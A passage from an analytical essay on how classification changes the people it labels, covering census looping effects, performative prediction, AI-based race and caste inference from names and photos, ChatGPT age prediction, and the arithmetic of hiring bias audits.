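But Tsou's definition of a loop counts only changes that force experts to revise the category, and the Indian evidence requires a broader idea of feedback. In the invented port, the clerk's form fitted the families better each time, so nobody had reason to revise it. Khalidi notes that looping can stabilise a kind in this way, and credits the philosopher Ron Mallon with the observation.

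### Five conditions for a full loop

The historical cases and the philosophers' arguments together suggest five conditions for a full loop, running from a label to people's responses and back to the record:

1. The label reaches the person, or reaches people who deal with them, such as employers or the police.
2. Something depends on the label, such as land, a college place or honour.
3. People can adopt the label, contest it or organise around it.
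4. The label stays the same for long enough that people can respond to it.
5. Someone repeats the measurement, so that the responses enter the next record.

Without the first condition, nothing happens, as with the woman in the port whose form lay in a cellar. The princely states beside the Punjab largely lacked the second condition, since no land there depended on a person's caste. The fourth separates the Telis from the Scheduled Castes. Officials moved the Telis between tables of occupation and tables of rank from one census to the next, which gave them little time to respond to either, while the Scheduled Castes have had an official list since 1936. India stopped meeting the fifth condition for most castes after 1931, so although OBC politics may have changed how millions of people thought of themselves, no national caste table recorded any such change.

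The third condition applies only when the feedback depends on what people call themselves. Feedback that depends on how others treat them, such as the effect of police registration on the Kallars' crime figures, does not require their cooperation.

Even when all five conditions hold, the loop may be weak, as it was for the word *preto* in Brazil.

### A worked example

Suppose an instrument, such as a census office or a computer program, sorts a population into two groups, A and B, once a year. Seventy per cent of people identify firmly with one group and give clear signs of it, for example a well-known caste name, so the instrument always labels them correctly. The other 30 per cent are uncertain and would describe themselves as neither. The instrument must still label them, so it gives each of them label A with a probability of 0.7 and label B otherwise. After each round, a fifth of the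 uncertain people adopt the label they have just received. From then on, they identify firmly with that group and give the same clear signs as its other members.

After *t* rounds:

share still uncertain = 30% × 0.8ᵗ

share gained by A = 0.7 × (30% − share still uncertain)

| Rounds | Still uncertain | Gained by A (points) | Gained by B (points) | Label agrees with self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
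| 0 | 30.0% | 0 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 1 | 24.0% | 4.2 | 1.8 | 76.0% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 7.6 | 3.2 | 80.8% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 10.2 | 4.4 | 84.6% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 12.4 | 5.3 | 87.7% |
| 5 | 9.8% | 14.1 | 6.1 | 90.2% |

Agreement has risen by twenty points, although the instrument's rule has not changed. If nobody adopted a label, every row would be the same as the first.

The instrument did not need to label the uncertain people correctly to reach this level of agreement. If it gave them label A with a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.7, agreement would still reach 90.2 per cent, but B rather than A would gain the 14.1 points. Two instruments that labelled most of the uncertain people differently could both pass the same test five years later.

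The change would not show in the instrument's own totals either. In the first round, the instrument assigns label A to A's firm members and to 70 per cent of the uncertain people, or 21 per cent of the population. After five rounds, it assigns the label to the original members, the 14.1 per cent of the population who have adopted it and a further 6.9 per cent who are still uncertain. The last two groups again total 21 per cent. An office that published only the labels would print almost identical tables every year while a fifth of the population changed how they described themselves.

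A researcher who validates the instrument by comparing its labels with self-identification would find, after five rounds, that the labels match what about 90 per cent of people say. That figure would be correct, and the people who adopted A are not mistaken about themselves. But it does not measure how well the instrument could detect identities that it had not helped to form. To measure that, the researcher needs self-descriptions from before the first round, or from similar people whom nobody has labelled. Agreement with those self-descriptions would still be 70 per cent.

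The survey also has to let people say they are unsure. If it forced unsure people to choose and they picked A or B at random, half would match their label by chance. Agreement would then seem to start at 85 per cent, which would hide much of the original uncertainty.

The switching rate of one in five a year is invented. It is far faster than the rate Cassan estimated in the Punjab, even though land was at stake there.

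### Population, coding and identity

In the example, the instrument's rule stayed the same, but census offices change their rules, and a new rule can produce what looks like a social trend. A group's count can rise because more members are born or move in, because officials code the same answers differently, or because people describe themselves differently. The feedback in the example is the last of these, a change in identity, so a researcher looking for it in real figures must first rule out changes in population and coding.

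The 2020 United States census shows how much coding can affect a count. It recorded 10.2 per cent of Americans as multiracial, up from 2.9 per cent in 2010, though the Census Bureau's own yearly survey had put the share at only 3.4 per cent in 2019. Newspapers reported a "multiracial boom", but Starr and Pao (2024) argue in *The Multiracial Complication* that most of the increase was a statistical illusion.

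The bureau had changed both its form and how it processed the answers. For the first time, the form asked people who ticked "white" or "black" to write in their origins as well. A program then compared up to six of these origins with the boxes a person had ticked, and added another race if an origin did not match them. Someone who ticked only "white" was counted as white and "some other race" if they wrote "Argentina", and as white and black if they wrote "South African". The bureau had relied on people to state their own race since 1970, but the program now overrode some of their answers.

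Starr and Pao consider other explanations. Births to parents of different races were rising, and some people change their answers from one census to the next. But both should have raised the multiracial count mainly among the young, as happened from 2000 to 2010. Instead, the count rose by almost 700 per cent among people aged 65 or over, and by less among younger groups. The difference is partly due to the small number of older people recorded as multiracial in 2010, but it still seems unlikely that older people led a change in identity.

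The yearly survey provides better evidence, because the bureau applied the new methods to it as well. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of Hispanics recorded as white alone fell by about two thirds, while the number recorded as white and "some other race" grew roughly eightfold. Neither births nor changes in how people identified could plausibly explain such a large shift in two years. In the census, the number of multiracial Hispanics rose from 3.0 million in 2010 to 20.3 million in 2020, which accounts for about 70 per cent of the total increase in the multiracial population.

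How much of the rise was real remains uncertain. The bureau has not published what the count would have been under the old rules, or the full answers others would need to work it out. The new question may also have prompted some people to tick a second box themselves. Coding every answer under both sets of rules would isolate the effect of the program. To isolate changes in how people identify, researchers would need to follow the same people over time. Anders, Campbell and colleagues link records from the 2010 census to later surveys for this purpose in *Ethnoracial Transformations?*. For surveys since 2020, however, the usefulness of such links depends on how much researchers know about what people originally wrote.

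The recoding changed the record but not the people, so it was not itself feedback, though it could lead to feedback. For legal purposes, the government counts a person recorded as white and one minority race as a member of the minority, and the headlines may encourage some people to think of themselves as multiracial. But the bureau did not tell individuals how the program had recoded them, so a white South African had no label to adopt or contest.

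### Performative prediction

Developers of machine-learning models also change their rules, often in response to the people the model describes. They retrain the model on recent data, and if people have reacted to the old model, the new one learns from their reactions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining stops changing the model. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

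In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the settings, written θ, that give the smallest average error on data from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model in use, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ), meaning the data people produce when a model with settings θ is in operation. Each round of retraining finds the best settings for the data that the last model helped to produce:

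θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average error on data from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model.

Their illustration is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same arithmetic works for surnames and groups. Suppose that half the population has the surname Reed and half has the surname Marsh. If there were no model, 70 per cent of Reeds and 30 per cent of Marshes would describe themselves as A. A model then publishes an estimate for each surname, and people respond to it:

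share of Reeds who say A = 70% + 0.2 × (the model's estimate − 50%)

The Marshes respond in the same way, starting from 30 per cent. The first model, trained on the original data, estimates 70 per cent for Reeds, and their share rises to 74 per cent. The retrained model estimates 74 per cent, and the share rises to 74.8. The numbers settle at 75 per cent for Reeds and 25 per cent for Marshes, where the model is stable. Its estimates then match the population exactly, but each is five points away from what people would have said without the model.

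The model with the smallest error would change people even more. It would estimate the Reeds' share at 83.3 per cent, which would raise their actual share to 76.7 per cent. The estimate would be nearly seven points too high, but the average squared error would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because there would be fewer exceptions among both Reeds and Marshes. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have a reason to make each group more uniform.

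Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β

The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can shift when the model's settings change. The error function's curvature, γ, measures how sharply the error grows as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how quickly the error's slope can change as the settings or the data change. Retraining settles down if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model, compared with how much worse nearby models fit the data than the best one does. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the surname example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 5 points to 1 and then 0.2. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the strength of the feedback approaches 1.

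If the response is strong or abrupt, retraining may never produce a stable model. Suppose that everyone refuses label A whenever the model predicts that at least half will choose it, and everyone chooses A otherwise. Successive models will predict that nobody chooses A, then that everybody does, then that nobody does again. Abrupt responses also occur in practice. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so a small change in the prediction can make a large difference to the pupil. A list of castes entitled to reserved jobs creates a similar cut-off.

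When feedback is strong, a single stable model may not exist, or may be impractically hard to compute. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found that developers can still achieve stability by choosing at random among the models from successive rounds of training. This mixture becomes stable however people respond, as long as developers use a standard kind of learning method whose average error comes to match that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

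Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining converges to. Hardt assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model, αf*, and a part that follows the model's current prediction with strength β (a different quantity from the β above). He also adds a penalty δ that discourages large predictions. Retraining then converges whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and it settles at

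f = α ÷ (1 + δ − β) × f*

With α = 1, β = 2 and δ = 4, the result is one third of f*. Without the penalty, feedback this strong would make retraining diverge. With the penalty, the model recovers the underlying pattern but gets its size wrong. It recovers the pattern only if people respond equally strongly. If a label matters more to Marshes than to Reeds, the stable model can also distort the comparison between them.

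Hardt's formula also lets developers measure feedback. In the surname example, the estimate for Reeds rose by 4 points in one retraining and by 0.8 in the next. The ratio of the second rise to the first, 0.2, is the strength of the response. This works only if the response stays constant and nothing else changes between retrainings. A new coding rule, like the one in the 2020 census, would invalidate the calculation.

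None of these results shows that a stable model describes people as they would have been without it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an extreme case. Suppose that people choose between A and B, and their choices closely follow the forecast. If it gives them a chance *p* of choosing A, the true chance is *p* + 0.01 for forecasts up to one half and *p* − 0.01 for higher ones. A forecaster who picks at random between 50 per cent and slightly more will be right on average and will find no reason in the data to change. Yet the forecast explains nothing about who chooses A and who chooses B. If the forecaster had announced that everybody would choose A, 99 per cent of people would have done so, and the same is true of B, so either forecast would have looked excellent when checked against what people then did.

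## How AI systems assign people to demographic groups

The invented model of the Reeds and Marshes gave everyone with the same surname the same estimate. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which American researchers, lenders and health insurers use to estimate race, works similarly but also uses where a person lives. Other programs label people from their full names, their photographs or the way they use a chatbot. The accuracy figures for all these methods depend on what the testers accepted as the right answer and how they treated people who fitted none of the categories.

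### Surname and address

BISG starts from a US census table that gives, for each common surname, the share of its bearers who are White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and so on. It then adjusts those shares for the person's neighbourhood:

p(race | surname, place) ∝ p(race | surname) × p(place | race)

The first term on the right is the probability of each race given the surname. The second is the share of all people of that race who live in the place. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program multiplies the two numbers for each race, then scales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

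Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are White, 35 per cent are Black and 5 per cent belong to other groups. Suppose also that one of them lives in a neighbourhood where Black Americans are four times as likely to live as White Americans are, and members of other groups are twice as likely as White Americans.

| Group | Probability from surname | Relative likelihood of place | Product | BISG probability |
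|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 28.6% |
| Black | 0.35 | 4 | 1.40 | 66.7% |
| Other | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 4.8% |

From the surname alone, the person was probably White. With the address, they are probably Black.

*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) explains that the calculation assumes surname and place are independent within each race. In the example, it assumes that Black people with this surname are as likely to live in the neighbourhood as Black people with any other surname. If most of the Black families with this surname live in another part of the country, 66.7 per cent is too high.

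A user of BISG can keep the three probabilities or give the person the most likely label. If a hundred people share this surname and neighbourhood, using the most likely label counts all hundred as Black. Adding up their probabilities gives about 67 Black people, 29 White people and 5 others, but doesn't show which people belong to which group. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) tried both methods on the Florida voter file, which records the race people gave when they registered. Using the most likely label overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Adding up the probabilities understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

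Probabilities that are right on average can still be misleading for particular kinds of people. BISG gives a Black family in a mostly White suburb a low probability of being Black, because most people there with the same surname are White. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports that in North Carolina, BISG mislabelled about 40 per cent of Black voters in the poorest areas and more than 65 per cent in the richest.

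The categories also come from the census. The Census Bureau publishes its surname table for only a few broad groups, so a program that relies on it may return "Asian" but never "Vietnamese", however distinctive the surname. The table also omits surnames held by fewer than 100 people. For people with these surnames, BISG has little information besides the address, and *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) reports that BISG's performance falls sharply.

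Chasalow and colleagues found a way to estimate how common surnames are in each group without a table of surnames by race. Suppose that members of a group, A, make up 10 per cent of one town and 50 per cent of another, and that 3 per cent of people in the first town and 11 per cent in the second have a certain type of surname. If the share of A with such names is the same in both towns, and so is the share of everyone else, then 21 per cent of A and 1 per cent of other people must have them. The program can then use these figures in the usual formula.

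The method sorts surnames into types using lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. The lists would not be enough by themselves. For example, a model's list of Asian surnames included Lee, but most Lees on the Florida voter file are White or Black. Researchers can choose their own categories, but they still need to know roughly where each group lives, which usually means somebody has already counted that group. Without that information, they need much better lists.

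### Surnames that change at marriage

Most married women in the United States take their husband's surname. If the spouses are of different races, the surname is evidence of the husband's race and may be misleading about the wife's. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured the effect in six southern states whose voter files record self-reported race and which together have more than 38 million voters. A version of BISG that also uses first names correctly labelled 64.8 per cent of Asian men but 55.2 per cent of Asian women, and 85.8 per cent of Hispanic men but 79.0 per cent of Hispanic women. Accuracy differed little between white men and women, and was slightly higher for Black women than for Black men.

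These gaps could have had other causes, but North Carolina's old voter files allowed a more direct test because they show the surname a woman used before she changed it. Dasanaike classified the same women twice, once by each surname. Among Hispanic women who shared the surname of a partner of another race, classification was correct for 10.9 per cent using the current surname and 50.6 per cent using the earlier one. For Asian women the figures were 13.5 and 40.1 per cent. Among women whose partner was of their own race, the earlier surname was no more accurate than the current one, as expected if marriage across racial lines caused the errors.

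Leaving out the women who shared a surname with a partner of another race reduced the gap between Asian men and women from 9.6 points to 4.9, so these women account for only about half of it.

Lebanon has a similar problem. Women there keep their own surname when they marry but register to vote in their husband's locality, so their place of registration is misleading rather than their surname.

### Full names and language models

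Older name classifiers learn from labeled names, such as those in a voter file. A large language model can skip this step because its training text mentions many people by name alongside their nationality, religion or ethnic group. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gave models a voter's full name and county and asked for a one-word answer: white, black, Hispanic, Asian or other.

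The main test used 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with equal numbers from four groups. It checked predictions against the voters' self-reported race. The table compares Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with a version of BISG that uses first and middle names as well as surnames.

| Self-reported race | Florida: BISG correct | Florida: Gemini correct | North Carolina: BISG correct | North Carolina: Gemini correct |
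|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.5% | 88.4% | 92.9% | 84.4% |
| Black | 67.0% | 81.7% | 65.2% | 80.0% |
| Hispanic | 93.1% | 92.3% | 81.2% | 84.9% |
| Asian | 60.4% | 72.8% | 74.4% | 84.5% |

In a Florida sample with equal numbers from each group, Gemini's overall accuracy was 83.8 per cent, against 78.0 for BISG. In a population that was 70 per cent White and 10 per cent each of the other groups, the same accuracy for each group would give Gemini 86.6 per cent overall and BISG 86.1. Both methods do better in such a population because White voters are easier to label, and the difference between them almost disappears. *STRATA* (2025) reports an error rate of 15.1 per cent for BISG on Florida voter data, well below its 22.0 per cent in the balanced sample. Gemini was about 15 points more accurate than BISG for Black voters, and this difference does not depend on the mix of the population.

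Dasanaike tested whether Gemini's advantage over BISG came from having memorized voter files during training. The advantage remained for voters from Alabama and South Carolina, which never post their files publicly.

Nobody in the test had reported a race outside the four groups, so "other" was always a wrong answer. The results therefore cannot show how the models treat people who belong to none of the four groups, whom anyone using this method on real records will encounter. The voters had also chosen their race from a list on a registration form, so even self-identification in these files means the closest answer available.

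Dasanaike also ran 35 models on smaller samples from four states. Thirty of them beat ordinary BISG in every state. With reasoning at its lowest setting, only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the version of BISG that includes first names in all four. Newer models were not reliably better, and a model's settings could greatly affect its accuracy. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned at length before answering, it labelled 91 per cent of a balanced sample as White, and its accuracy fell from 73 per cent to 33 per cent.

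Rewording the prompt can also change the label a person receives. In Dasanaike's earlier tests on 300 Florida voters, accuracy ranged from 75.7 to 81.3 per cent across six versions of the prompt.

Some models are trained on other models' guesses. Dasanaike raised a very small model's accuracy from 7.3 to 75.7 per cent by training it on about 1,200 names that Gemini had labelled. This is useful to researchers who can't afford to send millions of names to Google. However, the small model also learned Gemini's wrong labels as correct.

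Outside the United States, accuracy depends on how much names differ between groups. In Lebanon, where the voter file records each person's religious sect, Gemini correctly labelled 97.2 per cent of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2 per cent of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects. Dasanaike also used Gemini to estimate the composition of Costa Rica's electoral roll. The estimated Indigenous share was 0.2 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent in the census. The category list included "Indigenous", but many Indigenous people in Costa Rica have Spanish names, which barely distinguish them from other Costa Ricans.

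### Faces

A face classifier finds the face in a photograph, turns it into a long series of numbers and calculates a score for each category. Most classifiers then scale the scores to add up to 100 per cent. Someone who belongs to none of the categories still gets a label, and that label may have a high score.

Developers train and test these programs on labelled photographs, and the labels often come from strangers who looked at the pictures. For *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) needed the race of chess players, company founders and show jumpers whose photographs they had found online. Three paid workers judged each face, and the researchers accepted any label that at least two of them chose. They dropped people with no majority label, who made up 6 per cent of the chess players, 4 per cent of the founders and 2 per cent of the show jumpers.

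Ghosh and colleagues call the results "perceived" race, because no physical feature determines what race a person is. If a woman describes herself as Black but all three workers take her for Hispanic, a classifier that labels her Hispanic is scored as correct. Perceived race is a reasonable standard for some questions, such as whether hosts on a rental site turn guests away because of how they look, but it is a poor measure of identity. Leaving out the faces the workers disagreed on also makes a classifier look better than it is, since those faces are probably the hardest to classify.

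For gender, the researchers could use people's own answers, but the chess and equestrian federations and the business database had offered only male and female as options. The software used the same two categories, so it could not label a non-binary person correctly, and the test could not record the error.

The best-known findings about errors in this field are old. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial programs identified gender less accurately in people with darker skin, and least accurately in darker-skinned women. Ghosh and colleagues found in 2021 that DeepFace, a system developed at Facebook, tended to label women as men. Companies have since replaced much of this software, so the old error rates may not hold for current products.

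More recent work suggests that a photograph adds fairly little to what a name reveals about race, so people who keep their photographs off the internet do not make their race much harder to guess. Lee and Velez (a different Lee from the one who studied caste petitions) tested several methods in 2025 on American local officials whose race researchers had labelled by hand. BISG was right for 84.5 per cent of them, and a method that combined names with photographs was right for 88.8 per cent. Dasanaike later gave Gemini only the names and cities of 1,000 of the same officials, and it was right for 90.4 per cent. With a sample of 1,000, Gemini's lead over the method that used photographs could be partly chance.

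### Caste from a name

An Indian name often gives a clue to caste, but a program first has to find the part that carries it. Jadeja Kandhalbhai Sarmanbhai, a name from Gujarat, begins with the family name, so software that takes the last word as the surname will miss "Jadeja". To identify the jatis of Indian politicians, *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (2026) used a language model to pick out the relevant part of each name. A second program then looked for similarly spelled surnames in a database that links surnames to jatis. The database comes from People of India, a survey that the Anthropological Survey of India carried out long after Risley had used the same title.

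An earlier project, *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names* (2022), avoided the problem by training classifiers on whole names. It drew on public examination records and on electoral rolls with more than 7.63 million different names.

Neither approach can settle the caste of someone called Bhandari or Modi, the surnames that Bajaj noted unrelated communities share.

Most tests of language models ask for one of the four administrative categories rather than a jati. Dasanaike used two sets of 300 names, each with 75 names per category, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. One set came from land records in Bihar, which give the owner's jati. The other consisted of elected village heads in Rajasthan, whose official category is on record.

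| Official category | Bihar: Gemini correct | Rajasthan: Gemini correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Caste | 97.3% | 48.0% |
| Scheduled Tribe | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| OBC | 60.0% | 57.3% |
| General | 80.0% | 50.7% |
| All | 74.0% | 57.0% |

Many people in Bihar have surnames, such as Paswan, that other Indians associate with a Scheduled Caste. The Rajasthan names contained fewer such markers. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, correctly classified only 4 per cent of the Scheduled Caste village heads in Rajasthan but 85.3 per cent of those in the general category, which suggests that it defaulted to "general" when it could not infer a category. A later run with Gemini gave almost the same overall results, 75.3 per cent for Bihar and 57.7 per cent for Rajasthan.

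In India's parliament, some seats are open only to members of Scheduled Castes and others only to members of Scheduled Tribes. Gemini assigned 129 of 130 members from these seats to the right category. The legal restriction made the correct answers unusually certain, but the task was also much easier. There were only two possible answers, and 83 of the members belonged to Scheduled Castes, so a program that always gave that answer would have been right 64 per cent of the time. The result does not show that Gemini could pick out a Scheduled Caste member from the whole of parliament.

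Official categories can also hide a community. The groups that the British listed as criminal tribes now use several names, including Vimukta, meaning "freed". Sonavane and Bej, in *AI-based policing*, point out that the government has no separate category for them and instead divides them among the Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and OBCs. A program trained on those categories could assign every Vimukta person to the correct official category without identifying any of them as Vimukta.

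### Whether hiding surnames hides caste

Some Indian institutions have tried to prevent caste bias by concealing surnames. A government-commissioned report recommended in 2021 that interviewers for the national civil service not know candidates' surnames, and the Bihar Public Service Commission adopted similar measures. The India Forum's *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* (2026) argues that this will not work when software screens applications. An application without a surname may still include an address, a school, the father's occupation and gaps in employment, all of which are related to caste. Data scientists call this redundant encoding, meaning that several pieces of data carry the same information, so the information remains when one is deleted.

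The argument is plausible, and the American tests lend it some support. In Florida, Gemini was right for 76.0 per cent of voters when it had only the surname and county, and for 83.8 per cent when it had the full name, so first and middle names added information that the surname lacked. But the essay does not measure how well a program can infer caste from an Indian job application. An employer could test this by removing the surnames from old applications and training a classifier to predict the castes that applicants had declared. Hiding surnames would have worked for those applications if the classifier did no better than always guessing the largest group, but if it did much better, the other details would be revealing caste.

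A program can also disadvantage a caste without assigning anyone to it. If a company trains software to find applicants who resemble its past recruits, most of whom went to private schools in Delhi, the software may rank Dalit applicants lower because few of them went to such schools. This is not demographic inference, because the software has no list of categories and doesn't label anyone by caste. There is also no caste column that the company could remove from the data.

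Sonavane and Bej make a similar argument about the police. Indian police stations keep registers of "habitual offenders", a category that replaced the criminal tribes, and in some cities most of the people listed are Vimukta. The registers record people's caste, residence, associates and property, and the police are now entering this information in a national database. Sonavane and Bej warn that a program trained on these records to identify suspects could direct the police to Vimukta neighbourhoods even with the caste column removed. They acknowledge that nobody has documented how far the police single out Vimuktas.

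### Age in a chatbot

Companies that run chatbots estimate users' ages from their behaviour. OpenAI began doing this in January 2026 for ChatGPT, which more than a billion people use. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the information used: how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how their use changes over time and what age they have stated. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people talk about. The program works without a name or a photograph, and its estimate can override the date of birth a user gave when signing up.

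When the program classifies an account as a minor's, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The teen version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. It adds study tools and reminders to take a break, and it shows no advertisements. Parents can link their own account to set quiet hours and receive certain safety alerts, but they cannot read the conversations.

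Unlike race or caste, age has a correct answer, which a birth certificate can establish. But the program has only two categories, and OpenAI has it treat people it is unsure about as minors. Suppose, with partly invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the program misses 12 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults. It will move 88 minors and 45 adults to the teen version, so about a third of the people it moves will be adults. If OpenAI made the program more cautious, it would miss fewer minors but inconvenience more adults.

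OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rates. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* takes the 12 per cent figure from a Wall Street Journal report about the period when the company was planning an "adult mode". There is less evidence about adults being mistaken for teenagers, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in teen mode.

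Testers at Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tried to get the program to classify them as teenagers. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that they sent about 1,000 messages in a week from adult accounts, on subjects such as puberty, school lockers and homework. Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. In one reply, the chatbot discussed how much 13-year-olds differ in development, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

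The test shows that a language model can pick up a user's age from ordinary conversation while the program that classifies the account does not act on it. It does not give an error rate, because the testers were only posing as teenagers and other signals from their accounts may have suggested adults. A real child might also take more than a week to trigger the change.

If the program moves an adult to the teen version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age, and can keep using ChatGPT in the meantime. Another company, Persona, handles the verification and may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI either a date of birth or an age prediction. An identity document can establish the user's actual age, but a selfie may just replace an estimate based on behaviour with one based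 on the user's face. Once Persona confirms that a user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that user's age.

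## What bias audits count and what follows from the count

Once everyone in a set of records has a demographic label, an auditor can compare how a system treats the groups. The auditor chooses the categories, assigns people to them, computes a rate for each group, drops groups too small to judge and reports the results, which somebody may then act on. The Indian census offices faced several of the same decisions. In both censuses and audits, the early decisions are hard to see in the finished table.

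### From applicants to an impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use software to screen applicants or candidates for promotion to have an independent auditor test it every year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations and illustrates them with invented figures.

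The categories come from the EEO-1, a form on which larger American employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. The form lists two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, which give fourteen combinations. A broad category can hide differences between the groups within it. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 200 applicants of Indian descent and 30 of 100 applicants of Vietnamese descent. The audit will record 150 of 300 Asian applicants, or 50 per cent, which looks unremarkable if the rate for white applicants is 52 per cent.

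For each category, the auditor divides the number of people selected by the number who applied. The auditor then compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. DCWP's example for race and ethnicity looks like this:

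| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45% | 0.87 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

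The Hispanic row appears to contain a mistake. When DCWP divides the same applicants by both sex and race, it counts 395 Hispanic applicants and 172 selections, while the figures for every other group match the first table. Those numbers give a ratio of 0.84 and move Hispanic applicants from second place to last. The applicants are imaginary, but a reader of a real audit would need the second table to catch this kind of mistake.

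In 1978, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.80 is generally evidence of disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact when it applies the same criteria to everyone but rejects one group much more often. The invented employer who shortlisted 30 per cent of women and 45 per cent of men has a ratio of 0.67, which is below the threshold. The employer can still defend the practice by showing that the job requires it, and a ratio above 0.80 does not prove that a practice is fair. DCWP's rule uses the federal method of calculation but sets no minimum ratio.

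Among the fourteen combinations of sex and race in DCWP's example, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.80. The tool selected 7 of 17, which gives them a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90, so we can infer very little about the tool from this figure. Under the rule, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so anyone can work out the missing ratio.

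A percentage is an odd way to define "too small". In DCWP's other example, 168 people apply, so four Pacific Islander men make up more than 2 per cent of the pool and need their own ratio. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is easily large enough for a reliable rate.

DCWP's first example also leaves out 250 people whose sex or race the employer did not know, six times the number of Native American applicants. Suppose 60 of them were Black and the tool selected 12 of those 60. The selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 40.4 per cent, and their ratio would fall to 0.78 if the white rate stayed the same. The summary must include the number of people left out for this reason, but it can't show whether the tool treated them differently.

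### When the labels are wrong

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and a tool selects 400 from A and 200 from B. The selection rates are 40 and 20 per cent, so the impact ratio is 0.50. The auditor does not know who belongs to which group and uses a program to guess, which misclassifies a random 20 per cent of each group.

The 1,000 people labelled A are 800 members of A, of whom the tool selected 320, and 200 members of B, of whom it selected 40. The measured rate for A is therefore 360 out of 1,000, or 36 per cent. The same calculation gives 24 per cent for B. The ratio of B's rate to A's has risen from 0.50 to 0.67, although the tool's decisions have not changed.

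Random errors make groups look more alike because each labelled group contains some members of the other. The effect is worse for a small group. If A has 900 members and B has 100, the program labels 180 members of A as B and only 80 members of B correctly, so most of the people labelled B belong to A. If a tool selects 40 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B, the measured rates are 39.5 per cent for A and 33.8 per cent for B. The ratio of the measured rates is 0.86, so the tool passes the four-fifths test.

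Real errors are seldom random. A program that guesses race from an address makes its mistakes in particular neighbourhoods, and those neighbourhoods also differ in income. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines how this affects an audit. In its example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and a poor one has 30 of A and 70 of B. An auditor who gives everyone the most likely label counts the whole rich neighbourhood as A and the whole poor one as B.

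The first lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. It therefore approves 70 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, a gap of 40 points, but the auditor measures 100 per cent against zero. The second lender approves members of B slightly more often than their neighbours from A. Overall, it approves 55 per cent of A and 45 per cent of B, a ratio of 0.82, but the auditor finds 73 and 27 per cent, a ratio of 0.37.

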